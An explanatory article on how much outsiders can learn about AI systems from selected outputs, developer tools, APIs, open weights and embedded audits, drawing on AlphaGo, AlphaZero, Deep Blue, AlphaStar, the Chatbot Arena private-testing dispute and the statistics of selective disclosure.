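# What outsiders can learn about AI systems from selected outputs, developer-built tools, APIs and open weights

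## Five kinds of access and the questions they can answer

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide how much outsiders can see of them. A company may publish a few results, offer a tool that shows some of the system's analysis, sell access to the system over the internet, release it for download, or let an outside assessor work alongside its staff. Researchers, governments and customers must judge the system from what they receive, and the kind of access they have limits which conclusions they can reach.

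The board game Go allows a clear comparison because strong Go programs went from closed to open in about a year. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. When AlphaGo retired from competition in May 2017, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* a "special set" of 50 games that it had played against itself at full-length time limits. By then it had played millions of training games against itself. A Go professional that summer could replay the 50 games move by move, but could not find out how AlphaGo would have answered a different move, see its estimate of how far ahead it was, or give it a position from their own games.

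A year later the same player could do all of this with another program. On 2 May 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the release of the code and trained model of a Go engine that had won all 14 of its games against four top professionals while running on a single graphics processor (GPU). Slower machines were enough for amateurs. In the forum thread *Lizzie* (2018), named after a graphical interface for the open engine Leela Zero, a British 4-dan amateur described running that engine on a home computer that managed fewer than ten search steps per second. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), AlphaGo showed players only its moves, while the open engines also showed an estimated chance of winning in any position, how much that estimate fell if the player chose another move, and how the engine would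 reply.

Go players in 2018 still could not run AlphaGo, because DeepMind had not released its code or trained network. The open engines they used instead were proxy models, which are models people can access and study in place of one they can't.

### The game programs

Nearly all strong game programs rely on search. They try a move, then the possible replies, then the replies to those, and score the resulting positions. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Experts wrote its scoring rules by hand.

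AlphaGo and its successors score positions with a neural network instead. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, the version of October 2017. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). The search then runs many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average score of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so the search spends its time on moves that have scored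 well and on promising moves that it has hardly examined. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the resulting v updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, the program favours the moves that the search visited most.

Self-play uses the same search to produce training data. The program plays both sides of a game and stores two things for every position: the search's preferences among the moves (π) and the eventual winner (z). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

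(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is large when the network misjudged the winner, and the second when its move probabilities differ from what the search settled on. A better network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero went through 4.9 million games in about three days and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

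*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) presented AlphaZero, which applies one version of this method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

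DeepMind published the method behind AlphaZero but not its source code or weights, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019). Volunteers rebuilt the programs from the papers. In October 2017, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a Go engine modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Leela Chess Zero did the same for chess. Volunteers' computers played the self-play games and sent them to a central server, which trained the next network. The engine beat its first grandmaster in April 2018. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo, a 2019 Go engine using a more efficient version of the method, overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, with about a fiftieth of the computation Facebook had used.

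### Who chooses, and who can repeat the result

The five kinds of access differ first in who controls the evidence. Curation is the developer's choice of which outputs, tests or records outsiders see. It is strongest when the developer publishes only selected outputs, such as game records, sample answers or recorded demonstrations.

A developer-built tool lets outsiders explore a system within limits the developer sets. DeepMind released one for Go in December 2017. According to Yicai Global's *DeepMind Unveils AlphaGo Teach*, it covered 6,000 popular opening sequences, drawn from 231,000 human games and 75 games between AlphaGo and human players, and gave an estimated winning percentage for every move. A player could follow those openings and compare the estimates, but could not look up a position from the middle of their own game.

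An API (application programming interface) lets outsiders send their own inputs to a model and receive its outputs, while the model stays on the developer's computers. With open weights, anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Embedded access lets an outside assessor work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

| Kind of access | Who chooses the inputs | Who chooses which outputs outsiders see | Can an outsider repeat the result? |
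|---|---|---|---|
| Selected outputs | The developer | The developer | No, though some outputs, such as a proof, allow a direct check |
| Developer-built tool | The user, from a range the developer sets | The developer, through the tool's design | Only inside the tool, while it stays online |
| API | The user, within usage rules and limits | The user sees every reply, but the developer decides what a reply contains | Yes, while the developer keeps the same version available |
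| Open weights | The user | The user | Yes, given the hardware and the original settings |
| Embedded access | The assessor, within an agreed scope | The assessor sees them; the agreement governs what the public sees | The assessor can, while access lasts; readers of the report cannot |

The last column matters because developers make honest mistakes as well as select favourable results. When Facebook released ELF OpenGo, it first reported 200 wins in 200 games against Leela Zero. The Leela Zero team pointed out a problem, and Facebook found that its setup had given Leela Zero less thinking time than intended. Tian and Zitnick reran the series with 50 seconds per move for each side and published the corrected score, 198 to 2, the next day. Both engines were public, so anyone who doubted the corrected score could rerun the series.

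Tests run through an API are harder to repeat reliably, because the developer can update or withdraw the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore say that independent replication requires stable access, meaning continued use of one version after newer ones replace it. They add that stable access makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs. Filters on an API's inputs and outputs may also block a request or an answer, and the user may be unable to tell a filter's effect from the model's own behaviour.

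### Black box, grey box, white box and outside the box

Researchers who audit AI systems usually sort access by how far an outsider can see into the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses three terms from software testing and adds a fourth.

Black-box access means only sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs or some of its activations (the values computed inside it while it processes an input). White-box access is full access to weights and activations, and allows retraining. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people made and used the model: its training data, code and documentation, the developer's internal test results, and explanations from staff.

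Each increase in access allows more methods. With queries alone, an auditor can run test questions and look for inputs that cause failures. Output probabilities can guide that search. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, trace the internal computation behind an answer, or retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden ability appears. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. This would give an embedded assessor most of the methods available with a download.

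An ordinary API gives black-box access, or grey-box access if it also returns probabilities. Open weights give white-box access. Selected outputs give less than black-box access because the outsider cannot send inputs, and most developer-built tools also give less. The level of embedded access depends on the contract. One contract might let an assessor inspect activations, while another might offer internal documents and interviews but only ordinary use of the model.

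White-box access lets someone who downloads a model read and change any of its weights. Full access would also include the training data, the training code, the results of the developer's internal tests and records of how the company's staff use the model. Some developers publish part of this additional material. Facebook (2019) released the 20 million self-play games behind a retrained ELF OpenGo, along with 1,500 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Checkpoints let researchers follow how a skill develops, which the final weights alone cannot show. Facebook's team found that the model's ability to predict professionals' moves levelled off in the first tenth of training, while its playing strength kept rising.

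In the opposite case, outsiders know how a system was made but do not have the system itself. Chess programmers were in this position after the AlphaZero paper, which described the method but gave them no program to test. The description was enough for volunteers to build their own program, Leela Chess Zero. Tanksley and Wunsch argue that an independent rebuild confirms a method more convincingly than shared code would, although they estimate that releasing the code and weights would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. Their argument is persuasive for the method but does not extend to the particular network that DeepMind trained, which could have different weaknesses from Leela Chess Zero.

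### Four questions about a system

What counts as enough access depends on what an outsider wants to know. Most inquiries come down to four questions.

**Can the system do this at all?** One genuine success is enough to show that it can. AlphaGo's match against Lee showed that a program could beat a top professional, and people could accept this without seeing the network. It is much harder to show that a system can't do something, because an evaluator who fails to get a result may have used poor prompts, the wrong tools or too little time. Bringing out the best a model can do is called elicitation. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a dangerous ability that testers miss, and they expect deeper access and more time to make such misses rarer.

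**How often does it succeed or fail?** To answer this, outsiders need to know how many attempts the published results were drawn from and under what conditions those attempts were made. Lee won one of his five games against AlphaGo. If those games were independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's rate of losing to him would run from about 0.5% to about 72%. The match showed that AlphaGo could lose but gave almost no information about how often it would. ELF OpenGo's 198 wins in 200 games support a much tighter estimate, but only for games against one version of Leela Zero at 50 seconds per move.

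**How does it work inside?** Outputs alone often don't show this. A spectator watching AlphaGo Zero could not have told how much of its strength came from the network and how much from the search. DeepMind could measure this by switching the search off. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 and the network alone at 3,055, slightly below the 2015 AlphaGo's 3,144.

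**How was it made, and how do people use it?** Even complete weights may not help answer this. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee learned partly from records of human games. Outsiders know this because DeepMind described the training, and its account of AlphaGo Zero became more credible when others successfully rebuilt the system. For current AI systems, the question also covers what a company's own tests found, which warnings its managers received, and what work the company already gives the model internally.

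These questions have become pressing because, by late 2026, the leading AI companies have models stronger than any they have released. An unreleased model has no public API and no file to download, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes about it and on the assessors to whom the company gives access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm without reaching customers, for instance when the company uses it internally, yet most outside assessments rely on public information and products. They want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff.

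Assessors who do get access before a release may have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the private evaluator Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

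## How selection changes what a sample proves

When a company publishes an impressive result, readers often do not know the denominator, which is the number of attempts the company made. Without it, they cannot tell whether the system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

### What 300 attempts can show

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. It fails one attempt with probability 0.99 and two in a row with probability 0.99 × 0.99. In general, if p is the success rate, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

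1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system succeeds in 1% of attempts, a developer that runs it 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one success to publish. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance.

Three hundred runs are much more informative when nobody has picked among them. A system that fails at rate p gets through n randomly drawn runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For such a series of more than 30 patients, 3/n is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk. If a surgeon has operated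 on 60 patients with no deaths, the risk of death is probably below 5%. By the same rule, 300 failure-free runs of an AI system put its failure rate below about 1%, and supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 runs would take 30,000 failure-free runs.

One success published from 300 attempts shows that the system can do the task, and if the output is a valid proof, readers may need nothing more. But they can learn almost nothing about the success rate from it, because even a system that succeeds 1% of the time would probably succeed at least once in 300 attempts. A series of 300 runs without a failure limits the failure rate only if it includes every run. A developer that made 330 runs and dropped 30 failures could publish the same 300 successes, although its system had failed about 9% of the time.

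The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but readers still have to judge how likely the rates below it are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. After 300 clean runs, a reader who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next run at 1 in 302. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, which gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%, gives 1 in 602.

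### Four successes from an unknown number of attempts

Bayes' rule shows how much the number of attempts matters. A reader might think a system is equally likely to be strong, succeeding in 90% of attempts, or weak, succeeding in 2%. The developer then publishes four successes, and the reader assumes it would have published four whenever it had at least four.

| Attempts the reader believes were made | Chance of four published successes, strong system | Chance of four published successes, weak system | Probability that the system is strong |
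|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | About 1 in 6 million | Over 99.99% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 57% | 64% |
| 4 or 200, equally likely | 83% | 28% | 74% |

If the developer made only four attempts, the four published successes are nearly conclusive evidence that the system is strong. If it made 200, a weak system would also have a better than even chance of producing four successes, so they favour the strong system by less than two to one. For a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts, the strength of the evidence lies between these two cases. The successes also raise the probability that there were 200 attempts, to 71%, because four successes are easier to collect from 200 attempts than from four. If the developer made 1,000 attempts, either system would almost certainly produce four successes, and the reader would learn almost nothing from them.

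The reader also needs to know how the developer chose the four outputs, because a weak system and a strong one could both produce the same four. The system is almost certainly weak if the developer states that these were the only successes in 200 attempts, but almost certainly strong if the developer picked its four favourites from 180 successes.

### The best of many scores

Selection can also inflate test scores. Any score based on a limited number of questions or votes is partly luck, so a developer that tests several models and publishes the highest score tends to publish one raised by good luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect it to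 be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

The gain grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. For normally distributed errors, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations with ten options, 2.25 with 50 and 2.51 with 100. The effect also occurs with other distributions. If F(x) is the probability that one score is at most x, the probability that all n independent scores are at most x is F(x)^n. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the highest score is on average above a typical one as long as scores vary.

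### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

This effect became the subject of a public dispute in 2025. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where users ask a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each a strength β and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The site converts β into points. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. After n votes between evenly matched models, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes.

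*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were testing several unreleased models on the site and making public only the score of the one they released. The site removed private tests from the data it published, so the researchers sampled 5,864 head-to-head comparisons themselves between January and March 2025. They prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves, and from the answers identified 64 private models from 10 organisations. Meta had 27, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Models can be wrong about who made them, and the short sampling period happened to fall just before Meta's launch. According to the paper's NeurIPS abstract, the company with 27 variants then released one model publicly, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

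Singh's team measured the effect directly by entering one model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling the leaderboard's operators. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and also supplied data for the study.

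The team used simulations to estimate the effect of testing more variants. In the revised paper, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box still gives a gain of about 100 points for ten. In another simulation, a company with weaker models on average could outrank a stronger rival by entering several and publishing the best, if the rival entered only one.

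LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new users voted on the released model. It attributed the gap between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B to ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. It also denied favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

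The operators' main objection, made in the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, was that the original simulation mixed random error with real differences between variants. They argued that removing weak variants is useful because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

The two sides give similar estimates of the gain from random error. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, σ√(2 ln n), gives a gain of about 18 points. The formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain for 50 variants. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points, near the operators' 11. The larger figures come from assuming that the variants truly differ. If their real strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of 50 is about 47 points. About 43 of those points reflect real superiority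 over the average variant, and about 4 are luck that later votes would remove.

The operators are therefore right that luck explains little of a large gain. But a company that tests 27 variants still has an advantage over one that tests a single model, because it can find out which version the site's users prefer, and that version may not be better at anything else. To test this, the Singh team trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions drawn from the site, the copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the second copy scored 65.9%, slightly below the first copy's 66.5%. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so the result does not carry over directly to votes by people.

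Meta's leaderboard entry shows how much a selected model can differ from the one people use. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators added the downloadable version separately and promised to update their policies. Users could not have learned how good the downloadable model was from votes on the customised one, however many votes it received.

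Singh and colleagues called for a ban on withdrawing scores, a limit on private variants per company, and disclosure of how many each company had tested. LMArena agreed to smaller changes. It planned to state that every company may test several variants and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena also planned to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. In a later introduction to the site, LMArena still described testing models privately under codenames and publishing scores only for those the public can use. Published scores come from a large pool of tests. By April 2025, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, users had evaluated more than 400 public models and taken part in more than 300 pre-release tests.

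### What silence reveals

Readers who cannot see the missing results can still ask why a company left them out. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, using models in which a seller can prove its product's quality or say nothing, but cannot lie. The central result is that the seller discloses everything. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) credits this result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, among others.

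Suppose companies' test results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers at first assume that a company that publishes nothing scored 50, the average. Companies above 50 then do better by publishing. Once they have, buyers know that silence means a result between 0 and 50, and assume 25. Companies above 25 now publish too, and the process continues until only a company with the worst possible result has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. It justifies treating silence as bad news, provided companies can publish at no cost, buyers can verify what they publish, and everyone knows the results exist.

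The last condition often fails. Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) showed that unravelling stops when the audience isn't sure whether the company has any evidence. By staying silent, a company with a poor result can then look like one that never ran the test.

The same 0-to-100 example shows how much this protects poor results. Let q be the probability that the company has run the test. In equilibrium there is a cut-off t, and a company publishes only results above it. Buyers' estimate of a silent company must equal t, because a company with exactly that result gains nothing either way:

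t = [50(1 − q) + q(t/100)(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q(t/100)]

If buyers think there is a 50% chance that the company ran the test, the cut-off t is about 41, and companies hide the worst 41% of results. At 90% the cut-off falls to about 24, and at 99% to about 9. A rule that makes companies register tests before running them would therefore push them to publish bad results even without requiring publication, because buyers would be suspicious of silence. Readers of a risk report can also see from a redaction that something was withheld, although the company may have a legitimate reason. Visitors to Chatbot Arena in early 2025 couldn't tell from the leaderboard whether a score was a company's only result or the best of 27.

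### When a selected sample is more informative

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that a sample chosen to impress readers can tell them at least as much as a random one. They compare the highest results from a larger pool with the same number of random results. In the basic case, described by Kirkegaard (2017) in *Discussion of "Strategic Sample Selection"*, an evaluator must accept or reject a candidate based on a result x = θ + ε, where θ is the candidate's true quality and ε is random error. The evaluator wants to avoid both accepting bad candidates and rejecting good ones.

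When errors are normally distributed, the best of ten scores can give a more accurate estimate than one random score. If the error in a random score has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten is too high by 1.54 on average, but its error has a standard deviation of only 0.59. The spread is smaller because a normal distribution thins out quickly at the top, so the highest scores fall within a narrow range. An evaluator who knows that the score is the best of ten can subtract 1.54 and get an estimate about as precise as the average of three random scores.

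Errors with a longer upper tail reverse the result. If they follow an exponential distribution, the best of ten scores varies about 1.24 times as much as a single score, so the evaluator would do better with a randomly chosen score. The condition in the paper depends on the reverse hazard rate f/F, the density of the errors divided by their cumulative probability. When errors are added to a fixed true value, selection always helps if the logarithm of f/F curves downwards, as it does for the normal distribution, and always harms if it curves upwards.

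University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives everyday examples of the choice between random and selected samples, such as whether an examiner should ask random questions or let a candidate choose from a longer list. In each case the benefit of selection depends on the evaluator expecting it. In an earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues attribute the gain in information to "anticipated selection". An evaluator who mistakes the best of ten scores for a random one will overestimate quality by 1.54 standard deviations. Even an evaluator who suspects selection needs to know how many scores there were, because the correction is 1.54 standard deviations for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of 100. The difference between these corrections is larger than the precision gained from selection. Publishing the number of private variants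 tested on Chatbot Arena would let readers make this kind of correction, at least for the part of a score that is due to luck.

A developer that wants to inform people can usually do better than showing its best result. Haghtalab and colleagues model a sender who has many true pieces of evidence, which they call anecdotes, and can pass on only one. The sender wants the receiver to make a good decision, but would like that decision shifted somewhat in one direction. With many anecdotes to choose from, the sender almost certainly has one close to the truth. Yet in equilibrium, even a small difference in preferences leads the sender to pass on one near the extreme. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so the sender gains no persuasive advantage on average, and the decision is less accurate, which leaves both worse off.

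When a sender chooses one of 100 anecdotes with normally distributed errors, sending the highest leaves the receiver with an error of 0.43 after correction, while sending the one closest to the average leaves an error of about 0.1. The highest anecdote is still more informative than a random one, which has an error of 1, but the receiver loses most of the information the sender could have conveyed.

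The loss is greater when extreme anecdotes are common. In the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, seeing the highest of several thousand anecdotes still leaves a receiver with about 0.9 times the error of seeing a random one. Seeing the middle of just three leaves 0.57 times that error. A receiver may therefore learn more from a poorly informed source who shares their preferences than from an expert who doesn't.

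The problem disappears if the sender can commit to a selection rule before seeing the evidence and the receiver can rely on that commitment. Haghtalab and colleagues find that the sender then picks the most informative anecdote, however much the sender's and receiver's preferences differ. For common distributions, this is generally the anecdote closest to the sender's own best estimate of the truth.

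## Published games, demonstrations and proofs

IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI have each asked the public to judge a system from games, demonstrations or proofs while keeping the system private. How much outsiders can check depends on the kind of output. A reader or a program can check every line of a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. Anyone can confirm the moves and result in a game record, and a stronger engine can later judge the moves, but the record doesn't show how the program chose them. Outsiders cannot check a company's statements about speed, training or the number of attempts unless the company also releases the underlying records.

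### Deep Blue's logs

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, recounts that Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, in 1989. In the May 1997 match against Deep Blue, he won the first game but lost the second, in which the computer passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that shut down his counterplay. Kasparov thought this choice was too human for a machine and suspected that a person had intervened. He asked for the logs, which recorded the lines of play the computer had examined and the scores it had given them.

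IBM denied that anyone had helped the computer during the games. It agreed to seal the printouts but would not promise to show them to Kasparov. After the match, IBM turned down his demand for a rematch and retired the machine, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. IBM later posted the logs on its website.

The logs showed what Deep Blue had calculated, but they could not fully rule out cheating, because IBM had produced them and nobody outside the company could run Deep Blue to see whether it would choose the same moves again. The game record contained some evidence against Kasparov's suspicion. He had resigned game 2 in a position that was possibly drawn, and a strong human helper would probably not have given him the chance to draw. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov wrote that he no longer believed Deep Blue had cheated.

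A move from game 1 shows how easily observers can misread a program they cannot inspect. On move 44, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move with no obvious purpose. Kasparov and his assistants concluded that it must have looked far enough ahead to see that every alternative lost. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Nate Silver for the 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* that a bug had stopped the program from choosing a move, so it had played one at random. The game record would look the same either way. Silver suggests, plausibly but in a way nobody can test, that the misreading made Kasparov too ready to trust the machine's judgement when he resigned the next day.

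### AlphaGo and the ko fights

DeepMind's AlphaGo left a larger public record. It played five games against Lee Sedol and 60 fast games on Go servers around New Year 2017, under the names Magister and Master. DeepMind also published 50 of its self-play games.

After AlphaGo's first two games against Lee passed without a ko fight, some spectators suspected that the program could not handle one, or even that a secret agreement ruled them out. A ko is a position in which the players could go on capturing and recapturing a stone forever. The rules forbid an immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. A ko fight can therefore involve the whole board. Lee started one in game 3, and AlphaGo handled it well and won the game.

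That one game refuted the claim that AlphaGo could not fight a ko, but it did not settle whether AlphaGo avoided ko when it had other ways to win. Answering that question would require comparing how often ko fights occurred in AlphaGo's games and in similar games between professionals. The 60 online games suit this comparison better than the 50 self-play games, which DeepMind picked from a much larger number.

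Outsiders could also check the total number of online games, because the servers recorded every game the two accounts played. AlphaGo won all 60. By the rule of three, its chance of losing a game under those conditions was probably below 5%. However, the conditions favoured a computer, because most games allowed well under a minute per move.

Commentators also misjudged AlphaGo's objective. When it was ahead, it often gave up a point or two for no visible reason, and some of them counted these moves as mistakes. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero preprint that AlphaGo Zero maximised its probability of winning and treated every game as either a win or a loss. A bigger margin has no value under that objective, so giving up points is not a mistake if the win stays equally safe.

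Even a small disclosure of a system's internal estimates could explain what its moves alone did not. Lee won game 4 after a surprising 78th move. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, then wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79, when it still put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate collapsed only around move 87. Spectators could see that AlphaGo had started to play badly, and the estimates showed them that it had already been misjudging the position for several moves.

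### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The AlphaZero preprint of December 2017 reported that AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew 72. It won 25 of its 50 games as White but only 3 of 50 as Black. The preprint included the moves of ten of these games, two with AlphaZero as Black, and AlphaZero won all ten. A random sample of ten games would typically have contained seven draws, and the chance of it containing ten wins would have been about 1 in 1.3 million.

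The preprint gave the full score, so readers knew how often AlphaZero had won, but they knew much less about how it usually played. Commentators who described a program that gave up pieces for lasting pressure had seen only games it won.

Besides the 100-game match, AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times from each of 12 popular human openings. The results printed beside the openings add up to 290 wins, 886 draws and 24 losses for AlphaZero. A reader who saw only the main match result would not have known that Stockfish could beat AlphaZero.

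Critics objected to the match conditions, which the preprint described in detail. Each side had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with 1 GB of memory for its hash table, where an engine stores positions it has evaluated to avoid repeating the work. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Chess.com that the memory was far too small for that many threads. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, or 4.2 billion in a minute, while a 1 GB table holds roughly 100 million. Romstad also said that the fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions, and that DeepMind used a version that was a year old. Stockfish is open source, so critics could measure how much these settings weakened it, but they could not replay the match because they did not have AlphaZero.

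DeepMind answered many of the objections with a larger match, reported in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and a 32 GB hash table. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, a stored library of good opening moves. This time DeepMind released more than 200 complete games.

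AlphaZero was still stronger than Stockfish 8 in the 2018 match, when Stockfish had better conditions, but its margin was smaller than in 2017. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second, which corresponds to leads of about 100 and 52 Elo points. The longer games may explain some of the difference, since more thinking time tends to produce more draws.

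Other early conclusions need more qualification. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating its practice games. On a single chip, the same work would have taken more than two years. Silver and colleagues also thought their results cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta search, which conventional engines use, was inherently better for chess. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network but kept alpha-beta search, and the engine returned to the top of computer chess. This suggests that AlphaZero's advantage came more from its learned evaluation of positions than from its search method.

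The Go comparison was also narrower than later summaries imply. In the preprint, AlphaZero won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote that DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for much longer, and that they did not do the same for AlphaZero. The match therefore did not show which program was stronger after full training, though the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that AlphaZero slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero.

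### AlphaStar's replays

DeepMind's next major game program, AlphaStar, played StarCraft II, a real-time computer game in which two players build armies and command many units at once. A player who can give more orders per minute has a large advantage. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind (2019) announced the results in January with recordings of the games and a live rematch, which MaNa won. That made the overall score 10–1, as bit-tech reported.

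The 10–0 series and the live game tested different programs. According to the players' forum report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, the professionals in the recorded series faced several agents with different favourite strategies, so a player who found a weakness in one agent might not meet that agent again. AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once in that series. For the live match, DeepMind used a new agent that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. One game can't show how much the camera mattered, but it does show that the 10–0 score did not apply to every version of AlphaStar.

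DeepMind released full replays of AlphaStar's games, and players used them to dispute its account of the program's speed. DeepMind had reported an average of about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either of its professional opponents. The replays showed that in battles AlphaStar sometimes acted much faster than a person could, and with great precision. According to Boing Boing's summary, one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, argued that DeepMind had failed to hold the program to human physical limits and probably knew it.

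DeepMind's limits allowed both the low average and the bursts. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in an online discussion that AlphaStar could make at most 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, and 300 over any full minute. The first limit allows 50 actions in five seconds. If the program used all 50 in a single second, it would briefly act at a rate of 3,000 per minute without breaking the limit.

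Raw counts can also overstate professionals' effective speed, because many of their clicks do nothing. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that a fair comparison must also allow for mouse accuracy, camera control, and the difference between combat and other actions. Pietikäinen theorized that AlphaStar had picked up useless clicking from the human games it learned from, and that DeepMind had left the limits loose because it could not train the habit away. The replays are good evidence of how fast AlphaStar acted, but not of what DeepMind knew or intended.

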